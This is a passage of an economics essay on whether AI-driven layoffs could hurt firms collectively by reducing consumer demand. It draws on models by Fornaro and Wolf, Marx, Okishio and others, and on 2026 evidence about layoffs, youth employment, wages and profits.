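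The trap arises so easily because the example applies the zero lower bound directly to the real interest rate. If people expect inflation to match the Federal Reserve's 2% target, an interest rate of zero means a real rate of −2%, and the central bank in the example could keep everyone employed. According to the same formulas, it would lose that ability only if the capital share rose from 40% to about 50%, rather than to 43%. The zero lower bound therefore matters if the shift of income to owners is very large, or if something else has already pushed interest rates close to zero.

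Chen, who modelled a spiral of layoffs and weak demand, calls rate cuts "insufficient" because they support borrowing and share prices but cannot restore the labour share or create new tasks for people. That is true, but demand can recover even if neither happens. In Fornaro and Wolf's boom, the labour share stays at 57% and workers still have more to spend than before.

Interest rates are a poor tool for fixing the local shortage of customers in Banerjee and Wang's model because they are the same across the country. A central bank could keep national spending up and still leave one town with too few customers.

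### Why subsidize employment?

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments subsidize employment. The government would pay part of every firm's wage bill, funded by a tax on owners that doesn't depend on how much they earn or invest. The subsidy supports demand by raising workers' income and holds down prices by lowering firms' labor costs. Lower interest rates also support demand, but they tend to raise inflation.

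A subsidy of 5% of wages would return workers' share of income from 57% to 60%. If the real interest rate and investment stay fixed, the paper's formulas imply that output would recover from 93 to slightly more than 100. The government would collect about 3 from owners, leaving them with about 40 of their 43, as much as they had in the slump. Workers would have about 7 more than in the slump. The subsidy would also cancel the 4.6% rise in prices that full employment would otherwise require.

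Once everyone has a job, the subsidy reduces investment. Workers consume more, but output cannot rise any further in the short run, so the central bank has to raise interest rates, which discourages firms from investing. In a slump, the subsidy encourages investment because it brings firms more customers. Fornaro and Wolf conclude that governments should set the size of the subsidy carefully.

Most rich countries could get a similar effect by cutting their existing taxes on wages. They would have to replace the revenue, and the result would depend on how they did so. Fornaro and Wolf's tax on owners discourages neither work nor investment, but real taxes on profits or wealth usually discourage some investment.

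The subsidy in the model is too small to change which tasks firms automate. It works by keeping people employed in the remaining tasks and giving them more to spend, whereas a tax on automation is meant to change firms' decisions to automate.

### What happened after past productivity gains?

If central banks always raised demand in line with what the economy could produce, higher productivity would not reduce employment even briefly. In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, Galí (1999) tested this with data from the G7 countries. He assumed that only new technology can permanently change output per hour, and used this to separate improvements in technology from other causes of economic ups and downs. In most of the countries, employment fell persistently after technology improved.

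In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006), Basu, Fernald and Kimball measured changes in US technology as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labor and capital, and corrected for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. When technology improved, hours worked and business investment fell sharply at first, while output changed little. Hours and investment took several years to return to normal, by which time output had risen strongly.

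Both results fit an economy in which prices and spending adjust slowly. A firm that can make the same goods with fewer people needs fewer workers until its sales grow. However, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, found instead that hours rise after an improvement in technology. They traced most of the disagreement to how researchers treat slow, long-term changes in hours worked. Basu, Fernald and Kimball's method does not depend on Galí's assumption about permanent changes, so their study gives his conclusion useful support.

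These studies suggest that policy often fails to prevent a loss of work, but that the loss is usually temporary. They cover technological improvements of every kind, many of which did not move income from workers to owners, so they cannot show how long a slump would last if AI lowered the labour share.

Productivity and employment can also rise together. In the second half of the 1990s, US productivity growth sped up while unemployment fell to about 4%.

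### What central bankers said in 2026

Federal Reserve officials have discussed AI job losses, but they have worried more about inflation. In her February *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), Governor Lisa Cook warned that interest rates might not reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. She argued that rising unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean there is too little demand. Laid-off programmers, for example, may need new skills, which lower interest rates do not provide. Cook therefore thought education and training might work better.

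In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, by contrast, people lose their jobs because firms have too few customers. Policymakers would see unemployment rise in both cases, but lower interest rates would be the right response only to weak demand. Telling the two apart takes time. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), New York Fed president John Williams called understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges for economic policymakers.

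Cook's account of interest rates is closer to the model. She said spending on data centers and chips may have raised the neutral (or natural) rate, but the rate could fall later if AI increases inequality. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, similarly warned that when AI displaces workers and they spend less, extra spending by workers who gain from AI may make up only part of the loss.

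Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argued before taking office that AI would reduce inflation by making the economy more productive. But in an August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), he reported that prices had risen 3.7% in a year, well above the 2% target. He considered the 4.1% unemployment rate consistent with full employment and said the Fed should focus mainly on prices.

In November, Warsh presented three scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best one, growth is high and the US stays close to full employment. In another, growth is also high, but automation raises unemployment. In the third, the economy slows when AI investments disappoint and share prices fall. None of the scenarios describes a problem that starts with laid-off workers spending less.

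Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that Warsh did not mention inflation in that speech. Many of his colleagues blamed data center construction for higher chip, electricity and copper prices, and signaled support for further interest rate increases. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that permanently faster productivity growth could keep interest rates higher, because firms would want to borrow more to invest.

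The investment boom and high inflation resemble the early stage of Fornaro and Wolf's model, although officials gave a different reason for the inflation. These conditions make it harder for the Fed to help if layoffs spread while data centers are still being built. Lower interest rates would support businesses losing customers, but they would also encourage more spending on data centers and add to the inflation the Fed is trying to control. An employment subsidy or a cut in taxes on wages would involve less of this conflict, but Congress would have to approve it.

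## Do capital owners lose in the long run?

A slump caused by weak demand can cost owners years of profits, but once spending recovers, they still have their machines and buildings. For owners to lose in the long run, automation has to lower their income even after the economy has adjusted. Marx expected machines to reduce the return on capital throughout the economy. Some modern economists worry that badly paid workers will save too little to maintain a country's capital. Others reply that an automated economy needs neither workers nor their spending, so owners can keep getting richer by trading with one another.

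### Marx on competition and profit

Marx gave two reasons why employers might damage their own interests. The one about customers appears in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58. Every employer wants to pay its own workers as little as possible, but would like other employers' workers to be "the greatest consumers possible" of its product. Each therefore expands to sell to those workers, while all of them hold down the wages that those sales depend on.

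This comes close to the demand externality, but Marx thought higher wages could not solve the problem. Firms make a profit only if workers earn less than their output sells for, so workers can never buy everything they produce, and somebody else has to buy the rest.

Marx's better-known argument, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, concerns the rate of profit, or profit divided by the capital invested. The first employer to install a labor-saving machine earns extra profit because it has lower costs than its rivals but can still sell at nearly the old price. Its rivals must then install the machine too, and the price falls until the extra profit is gone. Marx held that the rate of profit ends up lower than before anyone had the machine, although no employer would knowingly choose that result.

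He believed this because he thought only human labor creates new value, while a machine merely passes on its own cost. Suppose an employer spends 50 on machines and materials and 50 on wages, and its workers add twice their wages in value. The profit is 50, or 50% of the 100 spent. If the employer instead spends 75 on machines and materials and 25 on wages, the profit is 25, or 25%.

A lower rate of profit does not make owners poorer if their capital grows enough. In Marx's example, capital grows from 1,000 to 4,000 while the rate halves, so total profit doubles from 500 to 1,000. He also described a case in which total profit falls, but there capital has grown so much that workers are scarce and wages rise. A wave of AI layoffs would push wages down. Marx expected crises to restore profits eventually, as machines lose value and unemployment lowers wages.

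*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) applies Marx's theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In its model, AGI makes production cheaper but creates no new value. If AGI replaced all workers, profit in Marx's sense would have no source.

This conclusion follows from how the theory defines value. Suppose 100 robots can replace any that wear out and build 10 more each year, without human help. By this definition the robots create no value, but after a year their owner has 110 of them, and most owners would count the extra 10 as profit.

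### Okishio's theorem

Okishio's *Technical changes and the rate of profit* (1961) challenged Marx's claim about the rate of profit. According to his theorem, if a new method lowers a firm's costs at current prices, its spread through the industry cannot lower the general rate of profit as long as real wages (what an hour's pay can buy) stay the same.

Suppose an economy has only machine makers and food producers, and workers spend all their pay on food. To make 100 worth of machines, a machine maker uses up 50 worth of machines and pays 30 in wages. Food producers have the same costs, so every firm earns 20 on an outlay of 80, or 25%. Then a new method lets machine makers produce the same output with 60 worth of machines and 15 in wages.

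| Situation | Rate of profit |
|---|---|
| Before the new method | 25% |
| One machine maker adopts it | 33% for that firm |
| All machine makers adopt it, and real wages stay the same | 31% for all firms |
| All adopt it, and real wages rise by 18.5% | 25% for all firms |
| All adopt it, and real wages rise by 23% | 23.5% for all firms |

Marx was right that competition takes away part of the first adopter's gain. The first adopter's rate of profit falls from 33% to 31% when its competitors follow, because machines become about 8% cheaper relative to food. But food producers also buy machines, so their costs fall, and every firm ends up with a higher rate of profit than the original 25%.

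Bowles notes an exception for goods that no other industry needs as an input or to feed its workers. For instance, a cheaper way to build yachts leaves the general rate of profit unchanged.

In the last row of the table, workers share in the gain. Their pay rises by 23%, enough to keep the ratio of profits to wages, measured in hours of labor, unchanged. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) derives conditions under which a cost-cutting method lowers the general rate of profit when this ratio stays constant. Under those conditions, firms do have a collective action problem, because each gains by adopting a method that leaves all of them with a lower return. But workers would need enough bargaining power to win large raises while firms are replacing them. AI seems more likely to weaken their position, in which case profits would not fall in this way.

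Okishio's theorem does not answer the argument about missing customers, because it assumes that firms sell everything they make in both situations it compares. It also holds hourly wages constant, but not total wages. In the example, machine makers need half as much labor as before for the same output, but the theorem does not cover how the workers they lay off will pay for food. It therefore undermines Marx's argument about the rate of profit, but not Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which firms lose revenue.

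Okishio later wrote in *Competition and Production Prices* (Okishio, 2001) that his own theorem has "no realistic meaning" if competition never brings the economy to a new equilibrium. He also found that competition can drive all rates of profit to zero under some conditions, even without new technology.

While prices are still changing, firms may also choose the wrong method. Nakatani and Hagiwara point out that a method can lower costs at temporary prices but raise them once prices settle. A company might make this mistake if it replaced its staff with AI while suppliers were selling it below cost to win customers.

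A company may even buy a technology that it considers overpriced because it is more afraid of falling behind its rivals. Ganz attributes this idea, "competitively coerced investment", to the economist James Crotty. Owners could then lose money by buying too many machines, even if their customers had as much to spend as before.

### When workers save too little

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy that shrinks because people save less. Wages and prices adjust until everyone has a job and firms sell all they make. This mechanism differs from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, although the abstract uses similar language, writing that smart machines "undermine their customer base".

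The country's capital comes from what young workers save for retirement. Some of them write software, and the technological change is that software lasts longer. Output rises at first. But as usable software accumulates, firms need less new code, so programmers' wages fall and they save less. The next generation therefore has fewer machines and buildings to work with, which lowers wages again. Interest rates rise because capital is scarce, but the young are too poor to benefit much.

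The 65% fall in capital hurts later generations, who own less because they earned less when they were young. People who are already old when the change comes escape this loss because they own capital just as it becomes scarcer and earns more. The model therefore has no separate class of owners who harm themselves by automating.

A related model, in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), has robots compete with workers directly. It finds that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations under these conditions:

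- People save a small share of their income.
- Customers readily switch from things that only people can make to things that robots can make.
- Workers depend heavily on traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, which savers may neglect in favor of robots.

For some parameter values, a small improvement in robots makes later generations poorer, but a large one makes them richer. Using a simpler model, *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, by Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, finds that better robots can even reduce the robots' own output after a generation, because the workers who compete with them earn too little to save for new robots. In these models, a government could prevent the harm by redistributing between generations, for example by taxing the old, who gain from better robots, and giving the money to the young, who would save part of it.

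All these results depend on who saves. *Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* compares two kinds of savers in an economy where machines can replace workers. If each generation saves only from its wages, growth stops, because automation holds down wages and therefore investment. If the savers are long-lived households that also reinvest their profits, the economy can grow without limit, even if technology stops improving. For instance, owners who earn 6% a year on their capital and consume 4% of it increase their capital by 2% a year, even if wages never rise.

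The United States is probably closer to the second case, at least for business capital. The wealthy households that own most corporate shares can keep investing without wages. Many also leave much of their wealth to heirs, whereas the old in Benzell and colleagues' model spend all of theirs. Lower saving by workers is a greater threat where pensions and household savings pay for most investment.

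### An economy without human customers

The strongest challenge to the idea that owners need workers' spending comes from imagining full automation. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that demand has no value in itself, because customers are useful only for what they give in exchange. For example, lions would gladly eat a farmer's food, but the farmer would get nothing for it.

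On this view, owners would gain nothing by funding a basic income just to have customers. If they paid 100 in taxes and the unemployed spent it in their shops, the owners would get their money back but have given away the goods. This is true when an economy is producing all it can. In a slump, firms could make the extra goods with idle workers and machines, so the same transfer might cost owners little or nothing.

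Companies run by AI could also be each other's customers. One might sell electricity to a second, which makes chips for a third, which designs power stations for the first. According to cousin_it, they need no final consumer because they can produce in order to grow, spending their earnings on more land and equipment. One commenter on the post adds that robots could build yachts for billionaires directly.

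Under Kalecki's identity, lost wages do not lower total profits as long as owners and firms buy everything that workers no longer buy.

Marx rejected a version of this argument. In *Capital*, he wrote that capitalists could not simply consume one another's products, because their aim is to expand their capital, not to consume. In the *Grundrisse*, he accepted that producers' orders for coal and machines create enough demand while producers trade among themselves, but thought these orders would no longer be enough once the final product reached consumers who could not buy enough of it.

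That is a good objection in today's economy, where a steel mill's orders depend on somebody eventually wanting a car. Companies that build data centers also expect to earn the money back from businesses that mostly serve households. The objection works less well against cousin_it's scenario, in which expansion is the goal and there may be no final product, because an owner who wants only to expand still has a use for other owners' machines. Marx wrote that capitalism tends towards "production as an end in itself".

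*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys economists' models of highly automated economies and concludes that the predicted path of output depends heavily on the assumptions. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for example, describe scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. Other economists disagree about whether growth would become explosive or be limited by the tasks that machines do badly. Such models usually assume that people spend or invest all their income. They are therefore good evidence that production could continue without workers, but they do not test whether owners would buy enough of the output.

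Owners can gain even if some work still needs people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy where computers can do all the mental work, but people still have to do some essential physical work. In its main case, output is

Y = A × C^(1 − β) × L^β

Here C is the mental work done by computers, L is the physical work done by people, and A is the level of technology. If markets are competitive, workers receive a share β of national income however much computing power the economy has.

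If β is 0.3, doubling the amount of computing raises output by only about 62%, because the number of people doing physical work has not changed. Total wages and owners' total income also rise by 62%, but owners now have twice as many computers, so each computer earns 19% less. As in Marx's example, the rate of profit falls while total profit grows, but here the cause is different and workers get richer too. The fixed shares depend on this formula, so workers could receive more or less in other versions.

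Full automation poses a different danger to owners, because production that can run without human workers or customers may also be able to run without human owners. Another commenter on cousin_it's post makes this point by changing the yacht example so that robots build yachts for other robots.

Competition could shrink human owners' share of the economy even if nobody seized their property. Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 6% a year on their capital. One pays out 4% for its owners to consume and grows by 2% a year, while the other is fully automated and reinvests everything. After 50 years, the second company is almost seven times as large as the first. The human owners are richer than when they started, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. Their future then depends on whether laws continue to protect their claims, which depends on political power and control of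 AI rather than on consumer demand.

### What owners have at stake

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Today's shops, restaurants and apartment buildings serve people who mostly live on wages, and capital owners cannot quickly turn these buildings into rocket factories. Firms would have to replace much of this capital before they could produce mainly for capital owners and each other.

The length of that transition determines whether later gains make up for earlier losses. Suppose owners' profits fall from 100 a year to 80 during the transition and then rise permanently to 120. If owners value next year's income 5% less than this year's, they lose overall only if the transition lasts more than about 14 years. If profits rise only to 110, they lose if it lasts more than about 8 years. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a slump of two or three years is unlikely to make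 owners poorer in the long run if automation then raises their profits.

Some owners would still lose permanently. A restaurant chain with large debts may go bankrupt in the second year of a transition, even if owners as a group are richer by the tenth. Marx described competition in a crisis as a "fight among hostile brothers", in which each capitalist tries to push the losses onto the others. Owners with large reserves can wait out the crisis or buy bankrupt rivals cheaply.

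The same is true of people who own a little capital. A laid-off accountant may have to sell the shares in a retirement account to pay the rent, and whoever buys them collects the later profits. Owners as a group can then recover even though many of the original owners do not.

Whether owners lose also depends on how much more they want. If they want larger houses, longer lives or colonies on Mars, their spending can replace that of workers once firms have switched to making those things. If they already have everything they want, firms will produce less, but owners lose little because they would not have used the extra goods.

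Owners have more to lose if they want to be richer but don't want to buy anything more. Each may then try to save by buying claims on companies' future sales, while none plans to be a customer. If workers can't afford the companies' products either, companies have little reason to build anything with those savings. Owners can bid up the price of existing shares for a while, but they won't get the profits they are hoping for.

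## What do layoffs, spending and profits show so far?

Firms can hurt one another by automating only if five things happen in turn: firms replace workers, those workers lose income, the workers spend less, other firms lose sales, and profits fall across an industry. As of late 2026, there are signs that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though economists dispute how much. Most of the evidence on lost income and lost sales comes from earlier layoffs and older machines. Nobody has yet shown that AI layoffs have lowered an industry's profits.

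### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced US job cuts and records the reasons employers give. In November 2026, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, 28% of the month's total and more than 16 times October's number, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the count. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025 and 21% of the total. But Blumenfeld reports that total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510. Cuts not attributed to AI therefore fell by about half, partly because government bodies had cut so many jobs the year before.

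These numbers are small for the US, where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. But the count includes only cuts that employers announce, so it leaves out small firms that let people go quietly and jobs that firms decide not to fill.

A few large companies can also change the count of announced job cuts a lot. Consumer products makers announced 16,807 cuts in November, their most since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and its home state, Ohio, had more announced cuts than any other state. Many of the workers behind November's increase may therefore keep earning wages for several more years.

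Employers can exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, but the count could also understate the damage. If a restaurant lays off staff because nearby office workers have lost their jobs to AI, it will probably blame the economy. Employers attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labor data company Lightcast recommend checking whether a layoff plan names the work that AI changes.

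Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use Block as their leading example. The company cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, and Dorsey said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. That may be true, but Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so the cuts may also have reversed years of rapid hiring.

Block illustrates how little revenue a firm loses when the workers it lays off spend less. It earns fees when people pay in shops through its Square card terminals, so it has an unusually direct interest in consumer spending. If 4,000 former employees each spent $100,000 less a year, their total spending would fall by $400 million. If 2% of that would have passed through Square terminals and Block keeps 1% of each payment, it would lose $80,000 a year, less than the pay of one software engineer.

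Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers announce. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from that summer in which about 3% of 1,250 US workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That share of the whole workforce would be nearly 5 million people, whereas Challenger has counted 214,218 job cuts that employers attributed to AI over the same period. The survey estimate depends on the answers of about 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go. About 9% of the workers surveyed credited AI with a promotion.

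### Fewer openings for young workers

Payroll records let researchers compare occupations directly, without relying on employers' stated reasons for layoffs. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with, then compared employment in higher- and lower-ranked occupations from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

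*No Widespread Displacement* (2026) summarizes the results of the study's August 2026 revision. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

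Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones, so the 19% gap does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Around half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, which matters for the demand loss because a young person who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer still has a salary to spend.

Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates discourage hiring, especially at technology companies that expanded when borrowing was cheap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for exposure to rate increases, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

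This is a good reply, but part of it has weakened. In the November 2025 version, the economists found a 16% relative decline after accounting for anything that affected a whole firm. This helps rule out interest rates, because a firm that finds borrowing expensive should hire fewer people of every kind. In the revised study, similar estimates still show a decline but depend more on the details of the method. The gap also shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the differences began before generative AI. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

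Other studies of young people seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and that their initial earnings fell by 13%. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both could be right, because part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving to lower-paying sectors, and those graduates still count as employed. Fairlie and Wu also looked at all recent graduates, most of whom did not study the most exposed subjects.

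The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes two more studies that conflict. Tucker finds that hiring of young people fell in industries exposed to AI just after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have started earlier. Johnston and Makridis, using data up to 2024, find that sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs.

Economists at the Yale Budget Lab looked for effects on the whole labor market. They reasoned that if AI was replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in vulnerable occupations should fall. Their first results, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, covered 33 months and showed mostly stability. In October 2026 they still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is consistent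 with the payroll study, which also found no widespread displacement. A change that affects mainly 22- to 25-year-olds in certain jobs barely alters the national mix of occupations.

### What executives report

Firms report little effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. In the US, a 0.7% cut would be about 1.1 million jobs, fewer than employers shed in an ordinary month.

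The executives answered no later than early 2026, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a survey of 734 executives published in May, with small expected job losses overall. Larger companies planned to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones planned to add technical positions.

Firms could also save on wages without cutting jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI by how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with a change in employment but not in base pay.

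Edlich and Slok, who work for the asset manager Apollo, attribute the slower wage growth to AI. The slowdown was greatest among service workers and the lowest earners, while top earners saw no significant change. Low-wage workers had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, so their wage growth might have slowed even without AI.

### How much income do displaced workers recover?

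In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. Research on earlier layoffs suggests that displaced workers recover much more in the long run. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise, which implies that they recovered about 75% of their lost wages.

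The table shows how much this matters, using the earlier illustrative values and assuming very many firms. Firms automate 70% of their tasks in every row. Changes in profit are measured in wages per 100 tasks.

| Lost wages recovered | Joint optimum | Gap (percentage points) | Change in profit | Change in profit at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 35 | 0 | +6.1 |
| 50% | 45% | 25 | +7 | +10.1 |
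| 75% | 57.5% | 12.5 | +15.8 | +16.5 |

If workers recover 75% of their wages, firms still automate too much, but the excess costs firms only 0.8 wages per 100 tasks, compared with 6.1 if workers recover 30%. Automation also leaves firms much richer than before. The collective action problem would therefore be real but minor if workers made a fairly ordinary recovery after layoffs.

The Pennsylvania figure is probably too optimistic for a sudden wave of layoffs. Workers' losses were larger in the first years, and the study left out people who earned nothing for a whole calendar year. The Pennsylvania workers could also look for similar jobs at healthier firms, but a laid-off customer support agent may find that other employers are automating the same job.

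Recovery also depends on how many others are looking for work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), studied men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following decades, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These results suggest that the income replacement rate, which the basic model treats as fixed, falls when many firms lay people off together, so each layoff reduces demand more as layoffs spread.

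US unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today. But in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Kaymak (2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster. If AI is the cause, it is lowering the income replacement rate even for people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

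### From lost pay to lost sales

People who lose their jobs don't cut their spending as fast as their income falls. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank account records to follow people who received unemployment benefits. Spending fell by about 6% when people lost their jobs, and by about another 12% when their benefits ran out, usually after around six months. So other firms may not notice most of the lost sales until months after the layoffs.

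So far, the lost income is too small to show up in national spending. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI costs US workers $28 billion a year. Americans spend more than $20 trillion a year on consumption, so even if workers would have spent it all, the loss is about 0.1%. In a more pessimistic calculation based on the YouGov survey, if 5 million people had lost a job to AI and each now earned $15,000 a year less, their combined loss would be $75 billion a year, or less than 0.4% of consumption. Inflation and interest rates can easily change spending by more than that.

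Effects are easier to find in a single town or region, where layoffs can be large compared with the local economy. Enrico Moretti, in *Local Multipliers* (2010), estimated that each new manufacturing job in a US city supports 1.6 jobs in local services, such as restaurants and construction. Later estimates are mostly smaller. When a city loses jobs, its local services should lose jobs too, much as the demand externality implies.

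In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (2020), Christina Gathmann, Ines Helm and Uta Schönberg compared German regions that had a mass layoff with similar regions that did not. The affected regions eventually lost many more jobs than the original layoff had eliminated. The extra losses were greatest at firms in the same broad industry as the plant that had cut its staff. If missing customers had been the main cause, shops and restaurants should have suffered most. Firms in the same industry are more likely to have lost a buyer for their parts or a local pool of skilled workers. Workers under 50 lost no employment on average, because many moved away and found jobs elsewhere.

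Industrial robots are the closest older parallel to AI. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Some zones had more of the industries that were adopting robots throughout the rich world, so their exposure didn't depend only on local conditions. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of people with jobs fell by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77%, relative to other zones.

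When Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect, both numbers fell by almost half, to 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%. Robots make goods cheaper, which benefits customers in other areas, so adding up the local losses overstates the national damage. The robot results also combine the jobs that robots replaced with the jobs that disappeared because local people had less to spend, so they cannot isolate the demand externality.

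### High earners can hide a fall in spending

Total consumer spending can hold up even while many households cut back, because high earners do so much of it. In 2025, the research firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top tenth of US earners accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending. On that estimate, if the other nine tenths spent 2% less, a 2% increase by the top tenth would offset almost all of that drop.

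The estimate is disputed. Moody's estimates households' spending from data on their income and wealth. In the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, where households report what they bought, even the top *fifth* accounts for only about two fifths of spending. Surveys tend to miss some of what rich people buy, so the true figure may lie in between.

High earners' spending could make AI layoffs less or more harmful to other firms. Those who own shares can spend more when AI raises share prices. But many high earners are programmers, lawyers and managers, whose work AI can increasingly do. When one of them loses a job, other firms lose more sales than when a low-paid worker loses one, at least once savings run out.

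Figures for total spending also need correcting for inflation. Prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, so consumers had to spend 3.8% more to buy the same amount. Even the corrected total cannot show whether a fall in spending comes from lost wages or from something else, such as high prices.

Announced layoffs have fallen at some businesses that sell to consumers and risen at others. Retailers announced 77% fewer job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, which would be surprising if shops were rapidly losing customers. But bars, restaurants, hotels and entertainment venues announced 6,327 cuts in November, up from 1,386 in November 2025. Neither figure shows whether sales changed or why.

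### Would falling profits prove the theory?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a test based on profits. They argue that a technology that lowers costs should normally raise profits, so if profits fall during mass layoffs, the demand externality is the likely reason. In March 2026 they conceded that the test needs displacement on a scale "beyond what has materialized so far". They said their paper identifies a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

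Among the industries they suggest examining, AI adoption and revenue are easier to follow in finance, because regulators require banks to publish a great deal about their business. But an industry that sells little to its own workers can stay profitable while its layoffs hurt other businesses, and the test would then miss the harm.

The test can also give a false alarm. Even if demand holds up, competition can force firms to pass on their savings in lower prices, and firms that have spent heavily on AI may then earn less than before. A recession also causes both layoffs and lower profits. These causes would be hard to tell apart in a month like November 2026, when US payrolls fell 92,000 short of forecasts, according to Sellers (2026) in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*, while inflation was squeezing customers and employers were citing both AI and the economy for their cuts.

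Rising profits would not disprove the theory either. In the last row of the table above, firms automate too much and still make far more than they did at the start. Comparing profits over time can therefore test only the stronger claim that automation leaves firms poorer than before. To test whether firms would have earned more if they had all automated more slowly, economists would have to estimate profits at a pace that no firm has chosen.

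Total corporate profits are an especially poor guide during an investment boom. Kalecki's identity implies that spending on data centers can keep total profits up while profits fall at the businesses where workers shop. Profits at firms adopting AI may also be slow to reflect its effects. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported productivity gains that had not yet appeared in revenue.

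A more convincing test would look at firms that depend on exposed workers' pay but do not automate much themselves. For example, researchers could compare restaurants in cities where many people worked in AI-exposed office jobs in 2022 with restaurants in otherwise similar cities. If AI layoffs reduce demand, sales and profits should fall more in the exposed cities, some months after the layoffs. Researchers would have to account for remote work, which is common in the same occupations and also takes customers away from restaurants near offices. They would also need to check whether the lost sales had moved to suburban restaurants, since that would not reduce the industry's total sales.

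## Can firms restrain themselves by agreement?

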